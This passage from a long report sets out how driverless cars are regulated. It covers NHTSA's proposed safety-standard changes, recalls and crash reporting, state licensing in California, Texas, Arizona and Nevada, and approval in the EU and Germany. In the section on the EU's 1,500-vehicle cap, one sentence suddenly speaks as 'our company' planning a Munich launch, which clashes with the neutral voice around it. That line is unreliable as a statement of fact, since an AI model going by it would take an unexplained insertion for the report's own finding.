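| 102, 103, 104, 110 | Gear shifting, windshield defrosting and wiping, tire placards | Proposed earlier in 2026 |
| 135 | Brakes | Proposed 26 June 2026; comments closed 27 July |
| 108 | Lighting | Proposed 23 October 2026 |
| 101, 111, 126, 201, 208 | Controls and displays, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels | Planned, as of July 2026 |

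A proposal does not change the standards until NHTSA issues a final rule. When it opened the Tesla investigation in September, NHTSA said that the existing standards remained in force until it finished the work.

The brake proposal is the most important for robotaxis. For cars without manual controls, it would drop the requirement for a brake pedal and a hand or foot parking-brake control but keep the stopping-distance requirements. Onboard systems would have to apply the brakes, so a car could not depend on a remote signal to stop. The brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, because any passenger might need the information. NHTSA left open how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop. Sidley points out that the proposal does not cover whether the car brakes at the right moment in traffic.

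The October proposal would let manufacturers fit blue-green lamps that show when a car is driving itself. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*, reports that it would also remove unnecessary manual controls. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, presents the package as a favour to Tesla, the only company Carter says has a car without a steering wheel. Zoox has one too, so the changes would help at least two companies.

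NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* suggests that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the updates are complete. Zoox may still need one, because its exemption also covers the window glass standard, which is not on the July list. A larger problem is that ending exemptions would also end the conditions attached to them. A company like Zoox could then certify a car without pedals and not have to observe weather limits, file monthly reports or provide a means of stopping the whole fleet, unless NHTSA had found another basis for requiring these.

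### Recalls, crash reports and guidance

NHTSA regulates how driverless cars drive mainly through its power to treat dangerous behaviour as a safety defect. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency services. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its cars to update their software, because they might not detect heavy smoke. The agency can use this power without any standard for automated driving, but it acts after a fault has appeared on the road.

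To find faults, the agency relies heavily on Standing General Order 2021-01, which it issued in June 2021. The order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes that involve an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Baker Donelson describes a bill on driverless trucks that follows the order and would cover, at a minimum, crashes that:

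- kill or seriously injure someone;
- hit a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian;
- set off an airbag;
- leave a vehicle needing a tow.

The reports reveal individual faults better than they measure safety. According to ABC News, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complained that nobody can calculate a crash rate because most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drove. The institute also found no clear standard for which incidents count. Waymo's comparison with human drivers was possible because it publishes its mileage. A federal requirement to report miles would let outsiders make the same comparison for every company and would cost the companies almost nothing, since the cars already record the distance.

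NHTSA also publishes voluntary guidance, which it has not updated since 2017. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket, a public file for comments, on what new guidance should cover. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, though the agency may extend the deadline. It intends to release drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them. Its summary for a United Nations working group, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, lists possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones, emergency responders and compliance with the traffic laws of different places.

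Binding standards for automated driving will take longer. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium with an affiliate of SAE to gather the data for them. Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029. That schedule looks optimistic, because a three-year project begun in July 2026 would finish several months later.

### Congress and the states

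The Safety Act already contains a preemption rule: once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state may have its own standard on that aspect only if it is identical. Texas can't, for example, require new cars to stop in a shorter distance than Standard 135 does. But no federal standard covers how an ADS drives, so the rule does not stop Texas from regulating that. Most of the argument in Congress has been over whether to bar states from regulating ADS driving before a federal standard exists.

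The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017 by voice vote. It would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles unless their rules matched federal ones. States would have kept control of registration, licensing, insurance, traffic law and crash investigation. The exemption cap would have risen in steps from 2,500 to 100,000 vehicles a year.

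A Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, in October 2017. It would have preempted state rules on the subjects that developers had to cover in safety reports to NHTSA, and it would have raised the exemption cap to 80,000 by the third year. Several Democratic senators objected that it displaced state protections without replacing them with federal standards. Trial lawyers wanted limits on arbitration clauses, because such clauses would keep injured passengers out of court. Supporters tried to attach the bill to other legislation during 2018, but the full Senate never voted on it, and both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

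In early 2026 House members reused the SELF DRIVE name for a bill that would raise the cap to 90,000 vehicles a year, require developers to prepare a safety case and preempt state rules on how the driving system performs. In May Sam Graves and Rick Larsen, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House transportation committee, introduced a separate bill to fund roads and transit for five years, the BUILD America 250 Act, according to NACo (2026), the association of American counties. Its provisions on automated driving cover trucks and other commercial vehicles, and would not settle who regulates robotaxis. Makers of the vehicles covered would have to document that the vehicles are at least as safe as comparable ones with human drivers. After the Zoox decision, Baker Donelson judged that the efforts in Congress had stalled for now.

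### One rule or fifty

Developers want one national rule mainly because of cost. A company that has to prove the same software safe to each state pays for the proof repeatedly, which is a heavier burden for a small company than for Amazon. Trips also cross state lines. A robotaxi in Kansas City might pick up a passenger in Missouri and drop them off in Kansas, and a driverless truck may cross five states in a day. NHTSA blames the "patchwork" of state laws for stifling innovation. The evidence for that is mixed. Waymo, the leading company, has spread to many cities despite the differences between states, but those differences may have kept weaker rivals out.

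The case for state control rests partly on local conditions. A system trained in Phoenix has had little exposure to snow, and local officials know which junctions flood. States can also act faster. A state that issues permits can suspend one as soon as something goes wrong, while NHTSA's dispute with Zoox over certification lasted about two years. NHTSA gave Tesla seven weeks to answer questions about cars that were already carrying passengers. The Zoox conditions give the agency a quicker remedy, but only for vehicles that need an exemption.

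The strongest reason for states to write their own technical standards is the gap in federal law. If Congress had preempted state performance rules in 2017, neither the states nor the federal government would have had a performance standard for driverless cars in the nine years since, and the public would have depended on recalls. Preempting the states only after NHTSA issues its own standard would avoid this, and the Safety Act already largely works that way. Local knowledge is a weaker reason, because a state can keep cars off the road in snow without designing a test for their sensors.

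## How do US states and cities license driverless cars?

The US has no federal driving standard, so each state decides what a company must show before its driverless cars can carry paying passengers. California requires test miles, a safety case and approval from two agencies. Nevada reviews the company as a transport business and caps its fleet. Arizona and Texas rely mostly on the company's written assurances. Tesla has therefore won approval for driverless taxis in Las Vegas, while its "Robotaxi" service in the San Francisco area still has a person in the driver's seat.

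### California: test miles and a safety case

Section 227.00 of California's regulations, in the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) *Order to Adopt*, bars anyone from running a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as the vehicle code and the regulations permit. The legislature allowed testing with a driver in 2012, and the DMV allowed cars without one in 2018. The DMV adopted much stricter rules on 28 April 2026.

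In California, a company now needs three permits in order: one to test with a safety driver, one to test without one, and one to deploy. For an ordinary car, it must drive at least 50,000 miles at each testing stage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It can't charge passengers until it has the deployment permit.

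The required mileage is easy to reach and is weak evidence of safety. Ten test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would finish a stage in about five weeks. At the American rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 0.2 crashes over the full 100,000 miles, so a system that crashed twice as often would have roughly a two-in-three chance of finishing without a crash. The minimum keeps out companies that have barely tested, but the main evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

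The safety case that California requires must present evidence on at least 14 subjects chosen by the DMV, which will evaluate it and may hire outside experts to help, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The federal regulator has encouraged developers to publish safety self-assessments for nearly a decade, but it neither requires nor approves them, and companies have tended to submit general descriptions. Some commenters objected that California's requirement goes beyond the industry's own definition of a safety case, but the DMV kept it.

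Before it grants a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. The rules don't define that phrase, so officials have a good deal of discretion. A company also needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including a change in the days its cars operate, and a modification can require more mileage and paperwork.

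According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies held permits to test with a driver in June 2026, down from a peak of 58. Six had received permits to test without one, and only Waymo had a permit for driverless deployment. The new mileage requirements can't explain why so few companies have received deployment permits, because Waymo and its former rival Cruise got theirs under the 2018 rules, which had no such requirements.

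### The passenger permit

A DMV deployment permit doesn't allow a company to sell rides. California treats a robotaxi operator as a charter-party carrier, the category that covers hired cars such as limousines. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses those carriers. The CPUC has a pilot programme, in which rides are free, and a deployment programme, in which the company may charge. Each has one version with a safety driver and one without.

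The CPUC focuses on passengers and leaves the car's driving to the DMV. To charge for driverless rides, a company needs the DMV permit, insurance and a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan covers how passengers find the right car, how staff respond if someone outside threatens the people inside, and how the service works for passengers who are blind or have limited mobility. The commissioners vote on a company's first application, but staff can approve later changes, such as adding a city, if the revised plan still meets the commission's requirements.

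The dates in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) show how long this second permission has taken.

| What Waymo wanted to serve | DMV approval | Filed with the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | Already held | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Part of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
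| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

Cruise's first application took about seven months, from November 2021 to June 2022, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. Staff approved two expansions within two months, which suggests that the process speeds up once a company is established, but the latest expansion took more than six months. Waymo filed that application 68 days after the DMV's decision. Three months later, staff asked how it stopped children from riding alone and what it did for passengers during a major disruption. Waymo answered within two weeks, and approval took another three months.

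Tesla holds none of the CPUC's autonomous vehicle permits. In March 2026 Pat Tsen, the commission's deputy executive director, said that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in California (Electrek, 2026). Its cars there carry passengers as ordinary hired cars with human drivers.

Companies need separate permission to serve airports. On 3 December 2026 the commissioners voted to extend driverless service at airports, unanimously according to Hale (2026), *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*. Until then, companies in the driverless pilot could not serve airports at all. The September draft, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), would require a pilot company to obtain the airport's written permission, show that its approved ODD covers the area, and add the risks of airport pick-ups to its safety plan. The vote should help Zoox and the Chinese company WeRide, which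 could offer free rides without a safety driver at any airport that agrees. Both hold pilot permits, according to an AI-written guide for travellers, 驾驶美学 (2026), *加州机场放开自动驾驶接送，第一次坐要注意啥？*.

The state's rules for hired cars also created a problem for Zoox similar to its federal one. They require a 19-point inspection that includes windscreen wipers, mirrors and a speedometer, and Zoox needed a state exemption because its car has none of them. The draft would remove the need for an exemption where state and federal law don't require the equipment. The CPUC has not yet decided whether children may ride alone. The rulemaking it opened in 2025 also covers the use of privately owned cars in robotaxi services (CPUC, 2025).

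### Traffic violations and restrictions

Driverless cars have no driver to ticket, so California's 2026 rules let a police officer who sees one break a traffic law issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. Covington dates this power from 1 July 2026. The California Assembly briefing gives 1 January, which is less plausible because the DMV had not adopted the rules by then.

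The notice carries no fine. According to the briefing, the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so officials may depend on the company to report its own violations. A human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence, but the rules set no equivalent threshold for notices. The notices give the DMV information it lacked before, but their value depends on whether the department acts on a pattern of violations.

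California's DMV can now restrict a driverless car company without suspending or revoking its permit. The 2018 rules gave it only those two options, so when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, officials had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. They can now order such a cut, limit the hours, roads or weather in which a company operates, or require it to put people back in the cars.

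On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Three of the cars had just entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get round a Highway Patrol traffic break. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May. The ban lasts until the company shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Its cars can still drive on city streets, which a full suspension would have prevented.

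The rules also replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, total miles and every "immobilization", when a car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away, on site or remotely. Companies must report immobilizations during paid service too, which the old disengagement rule did not cover, and say whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. Companies with testing permits must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more.

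California requires a visible sign that a car is driving itself and a two-way voice link for emergency crews, but Covington warns that federal vehicle rules could preempt such design requirements. California is less strict about remote staff than the federal regulator was with Zoox. Remote operators need a valid driving licence, but the DMV accepts a foreign one, so they may work abroad.

### Heavy vehicles

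Until April 2026, California did not allow automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds on its roads, though companies were already hauling freight with them in Texas and Arizona. Truck developers can now follow the same three steps, and they must drive 500,000 miles at each testing stage, including at least 100,000 in California. They can drive the rest in other states. This is one of the few American driverless vehicle rules that explicitly count experience from elsewhere.

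The new permits exclude hazardous materials, household removals, oversized loads and bulk liquids. They also exclude most passenger vehicles, although public bodies and universities may run automated transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds. Trucks may use streets with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less only when driving directly between places such as depots, warehouses and charging stations. Remote drivers, like truckers in the cab, may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift.

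The Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers, sued the DMV in August 2026 to have the heavy-vehicle rules repealed. Teamsters (2026) argues that the department adopted them through a flawed process and should first have studied the consequences of 80,000-pound driverless trucks. The union also has jobs to protect, but its point about weight is fair. The rules require a million test miles, ten times the requirement for a car, but at the general crash rate, human drivers would have only about two reported crashes over that distance.

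### Arizona and Texas: the company's word

Arizona first allowed driverless cars by executive order. Governor Doug Ducey signed one order in 2015 to encourage testing and another in 2018 that set terms for cars with nobody inside. A company had to certify in writing that its vehicle met federal standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic law, and would bring itself to a safe stop if the system failed. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 under these rules, and the legislature wrote them into statute in 2021. That gave companies more security, because a new governor can withdraw an order alone but needs the legislature to repeal a statute. To charge for rides, a company also needs the kind of state permit that Uber holds.

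Texas's 2017 law, Senate Bill 2205, let a driverless vehicle operate without a state agency first approving the company. The vehicle had to be able to obey traffic law, carry a recording device, meet federal standards, and be registered and insured. The law treated the owner of the automated system as the operator, so police could hold the owner responsible for traffic offences. It also barred cities from adding their own rules.

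In 2025 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which added a requirement that companies get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before running vehicles commercially with no human driver. A company must declare that its vehicles meet conditions much like those Texas set in 2017 and supply a plan for emergency crews. The department doesn't have to assess a safety case before granting authorisation, and the law requires no minimum test mileage. The department can suspend or restrict an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

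Federal law lets manufacturers certify the safety of their own vehicles, and Arizona and Texas have in effect extended this approach to how driverless cars drive. Companies can therefore start much sooner. Phoenix had public driverless rides almost three years before Waymo could sell them throughout the day in San Francisco, though this is partly because Phoenix's wide, dry streets are easier to drive. The risk is that officials discover a system's weaknesses through its crashes. Texas's 2025 law reduces that risk, mainly because the state can now withdraw a company's authorisation.

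### Nevada's August approvals

Nevada passed the first state law on automated driving in 2011. Today the Nevada Transportation Authority, which licenses passenger transport, decides who may sell driverless rides. On 20 August 2026 its commissioners unanimously approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari Services as "autonomous vehicle network companies" (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026).

The approvals cover only Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Tesla may run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in the first 12 months after it receives its permit, and Waymo and Aviari may run up to 1,000 each. The authority did not explain the difference in its announcement. The limits can't be based on experience alone, since Waymo has by far the longest driverless record of the three.

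After a vote of approval, the authority's staff check that each company has met the conditions, and only then issue the permit. The company must provide inspection documents, hold insurance, file its fares and let officials review its app. It must also comply with rules on disabled access and discrimination, and give emergency crews a telephone number staffed day and night. It must start service within 120 days of receiving the permit, so it cannot hold one indefinitely without using it. If it later wants a larger area or different operating conditions, it must seek approval again.

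Harry Reid International Airport lies inside the approved area, but none of the three companies may serve it without authorisation from the Clark County Department of Aviation. Airport trips are valuable to any taxi company in a tourist city, so the county's decision may matter almost as much to the three companies' business as the state's.

State approval also doesn't settle the federal dispute over the Cybercab. If Tesla's certification fails, Nevada's approval can't make up for it. Even a federal exemption would cover only half of the 5,000 cars in a year, so Tesla would have to fill the rest of its quota with cars that have ordinary controls.

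### How many states allow driverless cars?

In April 2026, 26 states allowed full deployment, according to a map in MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands*. The other 24 either allowed only testing or had no law on the subject. Buckley and colleagues reprint a state-by-state table for June 2023 that can be used to estimate roughly how many of those 24 fall into each group.

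| What state law allows | June 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 23 states | 26 states |
| Testing only | 10 states and the District of Columbia | About 7 to 10 states |
| Neither addressed | 17 states | About 14 to 17 states |

The ranges in the last column are based on the assumptions that three states moved up to deployment, no others changed, and both sources sorted states the same way. The third assumption is the least certain, because published counts differ for reasons that have little to do with new laws.

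Counts of states that allow driverless cars differ partly because compilers treat partial permission differently. The 2023 total of 23 includes three states that allowed only commercial deployment, which a stricter compiler might leave out. Counts also depend on whether compilers look beyond statutes. A count of statutes alone in 2020 would have missed Arizona, where the public could already ride in driverless cars under an executive order. A state with no law on driverless cars may also allow them by default, as Bryant Walker Smith argued for the country as a whole, but compilers usually group it with states where nobody has considered the matter.

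The rules for testing also vary by state. In California, companies can't charge fares during testing. Pennsylvania's application form for testers includes a question about whether they will charge fares, so a paid ride there could count as a test. New York and Massachusetts were also testing states in 2023, but they required a licensed operator in the vehicle.

Counts also contain errors. The 2023 table lists "AK", the postal code for Alaska, where Arkansas belongs alphabetically. In 2025, lawmakers in 25 states introduced 67 bills on automated vehicles, and Arizona, Louisiana, Montana, Nevada and the District of Columbia enacted laws, according to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules*. That list omits Texas, which passed one of the year's most important laws.

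Driverless cars seem to operate very little so far in most of the 26 states that permit them. Since 2021 companies have reported 1,352 crashes of automated vehicles in California, 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas and fewer than 100 in any other state, according to the California Assembly briefing. These counts suggest how much the cars are driven in each state, because crashes rise with miles driven.

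### What cities still control

According to the same table, 17 states barred local governments from regulating automated vehicles as of June 2023, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. The table doesn't count California, where the CPUC has refused to give cities a veto, so the number of states where cities lack a say is higher.

San Diego's Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the city's buses and trolleys and regulates its taxis, protested against Waymo's latest expansion. It feared that stalled cars would block trolley tracks, argued that the service would harm the taxi trade, and asked that cities and counties have a say in whether robotaxis can operate there. CPUC staff did not weigh these arguments because their task was to check the passenger plan against existing requirements. They ruled that the protest tried to reopen a policy the commission had already settled, and directed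 the agency to the open rulemaking, where the commission can change that policy. They approved the expansion in August.

*Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that by November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials were again asking for more control.

The case for keeping cities out of licensing is practical. A ride from San Francisco to San José passes through more than a dozen municipalities, and a few hostile councils could break up a service that most of the region wanted. A local veto could also protect an existing business, as San Diego's mixture of safety and taxi-trade arguments shows. But when the cars fail, the city has to clear the streets immediately, even if a state agency later writes better rules. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for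 two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

In California, local emergency officials can temporarily close an area to driverless cars by sending an electronic message, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The company must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The telephone rule would have helped more in the power cut than the closure power, because ordering a car to leave does little good if its software can't determine how to move.

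Cities otherwise keep the powers they hold over any vehicle, which affect how a driverless service operates but don't stop it. Buckley and colleagues describe managing kerbs and local infrastructure as a municipal responsibility. A city can decide where cars may stop to pick people up, reserve a lane for buses or close a street for a parade, unless the rule targets only driverless cars and state law forbids that.

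Pennsylvania tells cities about driverless car testing but does not let them decide whether to approve it. Its transport department shares crash reports with the affected municipalities and gives them a company's testing notice if they ask for it. The state, not the city, can ask companies to stop testing during a major event or near a complicated work zone.

Public bodies that run airports have more power over robotaxis than city halls do, because they can refuse a company entry. San Francisco's airport lets Waymo in but sends its passengers to the rental car centre, a train ride from the terminals, according to 驾驶美学. A city that owns its airport may have more influence over robotaxis there than on its own streets.

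## How do the European Union, Germany and Britain approve driverless vehicles?

In the United States a company can run a self-driving Jaguar without first getting federal approval for the car. In Europe an authority must approve the model before anyone may register it for ordinary use, and other authorities then decide where it may drive and whether it may carry passengers. As of October 2026 nobody had launched a fully driverless passenger service in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), though several American and Chinese cities had one.

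In Germany, EU rules govern the design of a driverless car and German rules govern nearly everything else. In Britain, only British rules apply because the country has left the EU. Parliament passed an act on self-driving vehicles in 2024, and the government is bringing it into force in stages.

### How the EU approves a driving system

A company seeking EU type approval submits its model to one national authority of its choice, and the certificate is valid in all 27 member states. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, sets out how those authorities approve the automated driving system (ADS) of a vehicle that needs no driver. It covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a set area (as robotaxis do), running between two fixed points, and parking.

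The company starts with its safety concept, a document describing what the system does within its ODD, what could go wrong, and how the design deals with each failure. The authority, or a testing organisation it appoints (called a technical service), audits this document. The audit resembles California's review of a safety case, but European assessors also check the system against a common list of technical requirements.

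The assessors then work through traffic scenarios that fit the vehicle's ODD, such as turning across oncoming traffic or reacting to a car that cuts in. A shuttle that never leaves a business park, for example, need not show that it can join a motorway. The company tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads, and it may use simulation if it can show that the simulated results match real ones.

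The authority also examines the company's safety management system, the procedures the company uses to find hazards, check software updates and learn from incidents. The company must make sure that its suppliers follow the relevant procedures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has widened that duty to cover any organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the system. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must notify the authorities of serious crashes without delay, report within a month any problem that it needs to fix, and file a yearly report.

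The 2022 regulation requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk. A footnote suggests an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. No company could prove that it met this target by driving before approval. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for miles, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence, which would take fifty cars running sixteen hours a day about a century. Approval therefore has to rest on the audit, the scenarios and the simulations, and the reports from the road afterwards matter a great deal.

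### The limit of 1,500 vehicles

In 2022 the European Commission opened the market to driverless vehicles, but only through the EU's small-series scheme, which waives certain requirements for vehicles built in small numbers. Under the scheme, a company may register at most 1,500 vehicles of one fully automated type across the EU per year.

The American cap of 2,500 cars a year applies to Zoox because its car has no pedals, but not to Waymo's Jaguars, which have them. The European cap of 1,500 a year for each type depends on the automation, so it would apply to the Jaguars too. The lawyer Baran Kizilirmak reports in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (2026) that more than 8,000 robotaxis were in commercial use in the United States and China by September 2026. Under the European cap, a single type would need more than five years to reach that number, and those cars would be spread over a union of 450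 million people. For our company, 1,500 cars are more than enough to start in Munich. The cap would become a problem when we had to decide whether to build a factory line for Europe.

The Commission has begun to lift the limit, starting with automated valet parking, in which the driver gets out at the entrance to a car park and the car finds a space by itself. According to Regulation 2026/481, parking came first because carmakers already have systems ready for mass production, and because United Nations rules on steering and braking now cover cars that either a person or a machine can drive. These cars can therefore get ordinary approval and don't need the small-series exemptions.

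The EU lifted the limit through two acts. Regulation 2026/481, which entered into force on 24 March, added technical requirements for parking. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) welcomed it as the end of the numerical limits, but manufacturers could not yet apply for approval in unlimited numbers because parking systems were missing from the list of requirements for that kind of approval. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) added them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 2 June and took effect twenty days later.

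The collision requirements are stricter for parking systems than for robotaxis. On ordinary roads, the 2022 regulation allows for some unavoidable collisions, such as when another car cuts in too late. A parking system must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path, which is reasonable at a top speed of 30 km/h. In the tests, assessors place an object in front of the car at awkward points, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp, and check that the car stops and later continues.

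The manufacturer specifies the size of the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Choosing an object the size of a standing child, rather than a toddler sitting on the floor of a car park, would make the test much easier. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for extra scenarios, and a careful authority would use those powers here.

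The limit remains for robotaxis. The Commission wrote that it was lifting the limit "starting with" valet parking, which implies that other uses will follow, but it gave no date. A wider package of changes to vehicle law is also going through the European Parliament. According to the Parliament's *Simplification of technical requirements and testing procedures for motor vehicles*, it would align EU type approval more closely with international standards and give the Commission more power to change the technical rules itself. With that power, the Commission could raise or drop limits without new legislation each time. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same package passed three parliamentary committees on 4 November by 105 votes to 39, and that the full Parliament was due to vote in December.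 The article covers small electric cars and child detection but does not mention automated driving.

### What stays with the member states

EU approval determines whether the car is acceptable as a product. The 2022 regulation expressly lets member states regulate how driverless vehicles circulate in traffic and how local transport services use them, and no state has to designate an area for them. Traffic codes, operating areas and taxi licences therefore remain national. Member states also decide who pays after a crash, within limits set by EU law. Motor insurance is compulsory in every member state, and a new product liability directive that treats software as a product applies to goods sold from 9 December 2026.

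A country without a law on driverless operation could therefore still not allow a car with a valid EU certificate to drive itself on the street. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation lets one country provisionally approve technology that the common rules don't yet cover, but this approval also concerns the vehicle and not the taxi service.

### Germany: four permissions

Germany had a law before the EU regulation. A 2017 act allowed Level 3 cars, and the July 2021 act on autonomous driving added Level 4. Kizilirmak lists four permissions that a commercial service must hold at the same time: approval of the vehicle, approval of the operating area, registration, and a passenger transport licence.

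The first approval a driverless vehicle needs in Germany is an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). Under the 2021 act, the vehicle must be able to drive within its operating area without a driver and obey the traffic rules. If it can't continue, it must stop in the safest place it can reach. It must alert a human supervisor when it has a problem, and the supervisor must be able to switch off the automated driving at any time. If an accident is unavoidable, the system must put human life above everything else, and it may not weigh one life against another by characteristics such as age or sex. An EU member state can't refuse an EU-approved car on grounds that the approval covers, so a company with an EU certificate should not have to prove the same design again.

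Next the company needs separate approval for the streets where it will operate. Each of Germany's sixteen states names the authority that decides this, so Bavaria's authority decides for Munich. It assesses whether the vehicle can cope with those streets and whether the service would endanger or obstruct other traffic. In the United States the company would largely decide its own operational design domain (ODD) and tell the state about it, whereas in Germany it has to return to the authority if it wants to add a suburb.

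In June 2026 the TÜV association, which represents Germany's vehicle inspection organisations, demonstrated in Berlin how such an examination might work. It simulated the test drive with EDGAR, a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich. Auto Bild's *Autonomes Fahren* described the demonstration as a robotaxi taking its driving test. Unlike a driving licence, which lets someone who passed in Berlin drive in Munich, an operating area approval is valid only for its area.

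Registration, the third step, gives the car its number plates. It is mostly routine once the first two approvals exist.

The last permission, to carry passengers, comes from an older body of law. Germany's Passenger Transport Act sorts services into categories such as taxis, hire cars and pooled on-demand rides, and a robotaxi company has to fit into one. Taxis serve the public at regulated fares. Hire cars set their own prices, but the act has long required them to return to base after a trip unless a new booking has come in. Legislators wrote this rule to keep hire-car drivers from competing with taxis for passengers on the street. It would send empty robotaxis back and forth across the city, which could cost a company more than any of the technical requirements.

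### The technical supervisor

Every driverless car in Germany must have a human technical supervisor, provided by the vehicle's keeper, which is normally the company that operates it. The supervisor can work from a control room and responds when the car signals that it needs help. They don't drive the car remotely or have to watch it all the time.

If one of the company's cars meets a lorry unloading in a narrow Munich street and can pass only by crossing a solid white line, it stops, contacts the supervisor and proposes a manoeuvre. The supervisor assesses the situation, and if they approve the manoeuvre, the car carries it out by itself. The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving when the car signals that this is necessary, assess the car's reports on its own condition, and act if traffic safety requires it. If the car makes an emergency stop, the supervisor must contact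 the passengers at once.

A German ordinance of 2022 requires supervisors to have, in effect, the qualifications of an engineer or a state-certified technician. That is demanding for someone who typically decides whether a car may go round a lorry, and it makes a large control room expensive. The act does not limit the number of cars per supervisor, which probably affects safety more than the qualifications do. One engineer could handle a hundred cars on an ordinary day, but in a power cut like the one that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco, most calls would go unanswered.

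German liability law needed little change. The keeper of a car has long been liable for the harm it does, whether or not anyone was at fault, so a victim doesn't have to find out whether the software, the supervisor or a sensor failed. The legislature raised the maximum liability for deaths and injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million when an automated system is driving, and the keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor.

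### What Germany has approved

The best-known system with permission for everyday use is still the driverless parking service in a garage at Stuttgart airport, built by Mercedes-Benz and Bosch and approved by the KBA in late 2022. The road approvals that made news in 2026 were for testing. The KBA let RWTH Aachen University test its research car "Karl" on public roads, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF's *RWTH Aachen darf autonom fahrendes Auto auf Straßen testen*. In November a shuttle called "BumbleB" received a test permit for public roads, according to *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026), from the German science news service idw. A test permit is a separate, lighter permission under the same act and doesn't replace any of the four.

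Kizilirmak describes Level 4 passenger services as mostly still in testing and pilot operation. Level 3 cars have reached series production but have not become common. In September 2026 Waymo announced that it would begin test drives in Munich and planned to open a commercial service to the public towards the end of 2027. *Revolution im Nahverkehr*, a Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger report on the Berlin demonstration, gave 2028 as the earliest year driverless vehicles might enter local public transport.

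Kizilirmak sees Germany's slow start as an understandable result of a law that deliberately puts testing and proof before rapid growth. That is surely part of the reason, but the comparison with Britain suggests that the law is not the main cause. Britain had no permit scheme for driverless passenger services until May 2026, yet that autumn it was at about the same stage as Germany, with paying passengers in London riding in cars that still had a human driver. Germany's five-year legal head start had gained it very little, because for most of that time the companies with working robotaxis were busy in America and China, which German law could not change.

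### Britain: a standard and a company that answers for it

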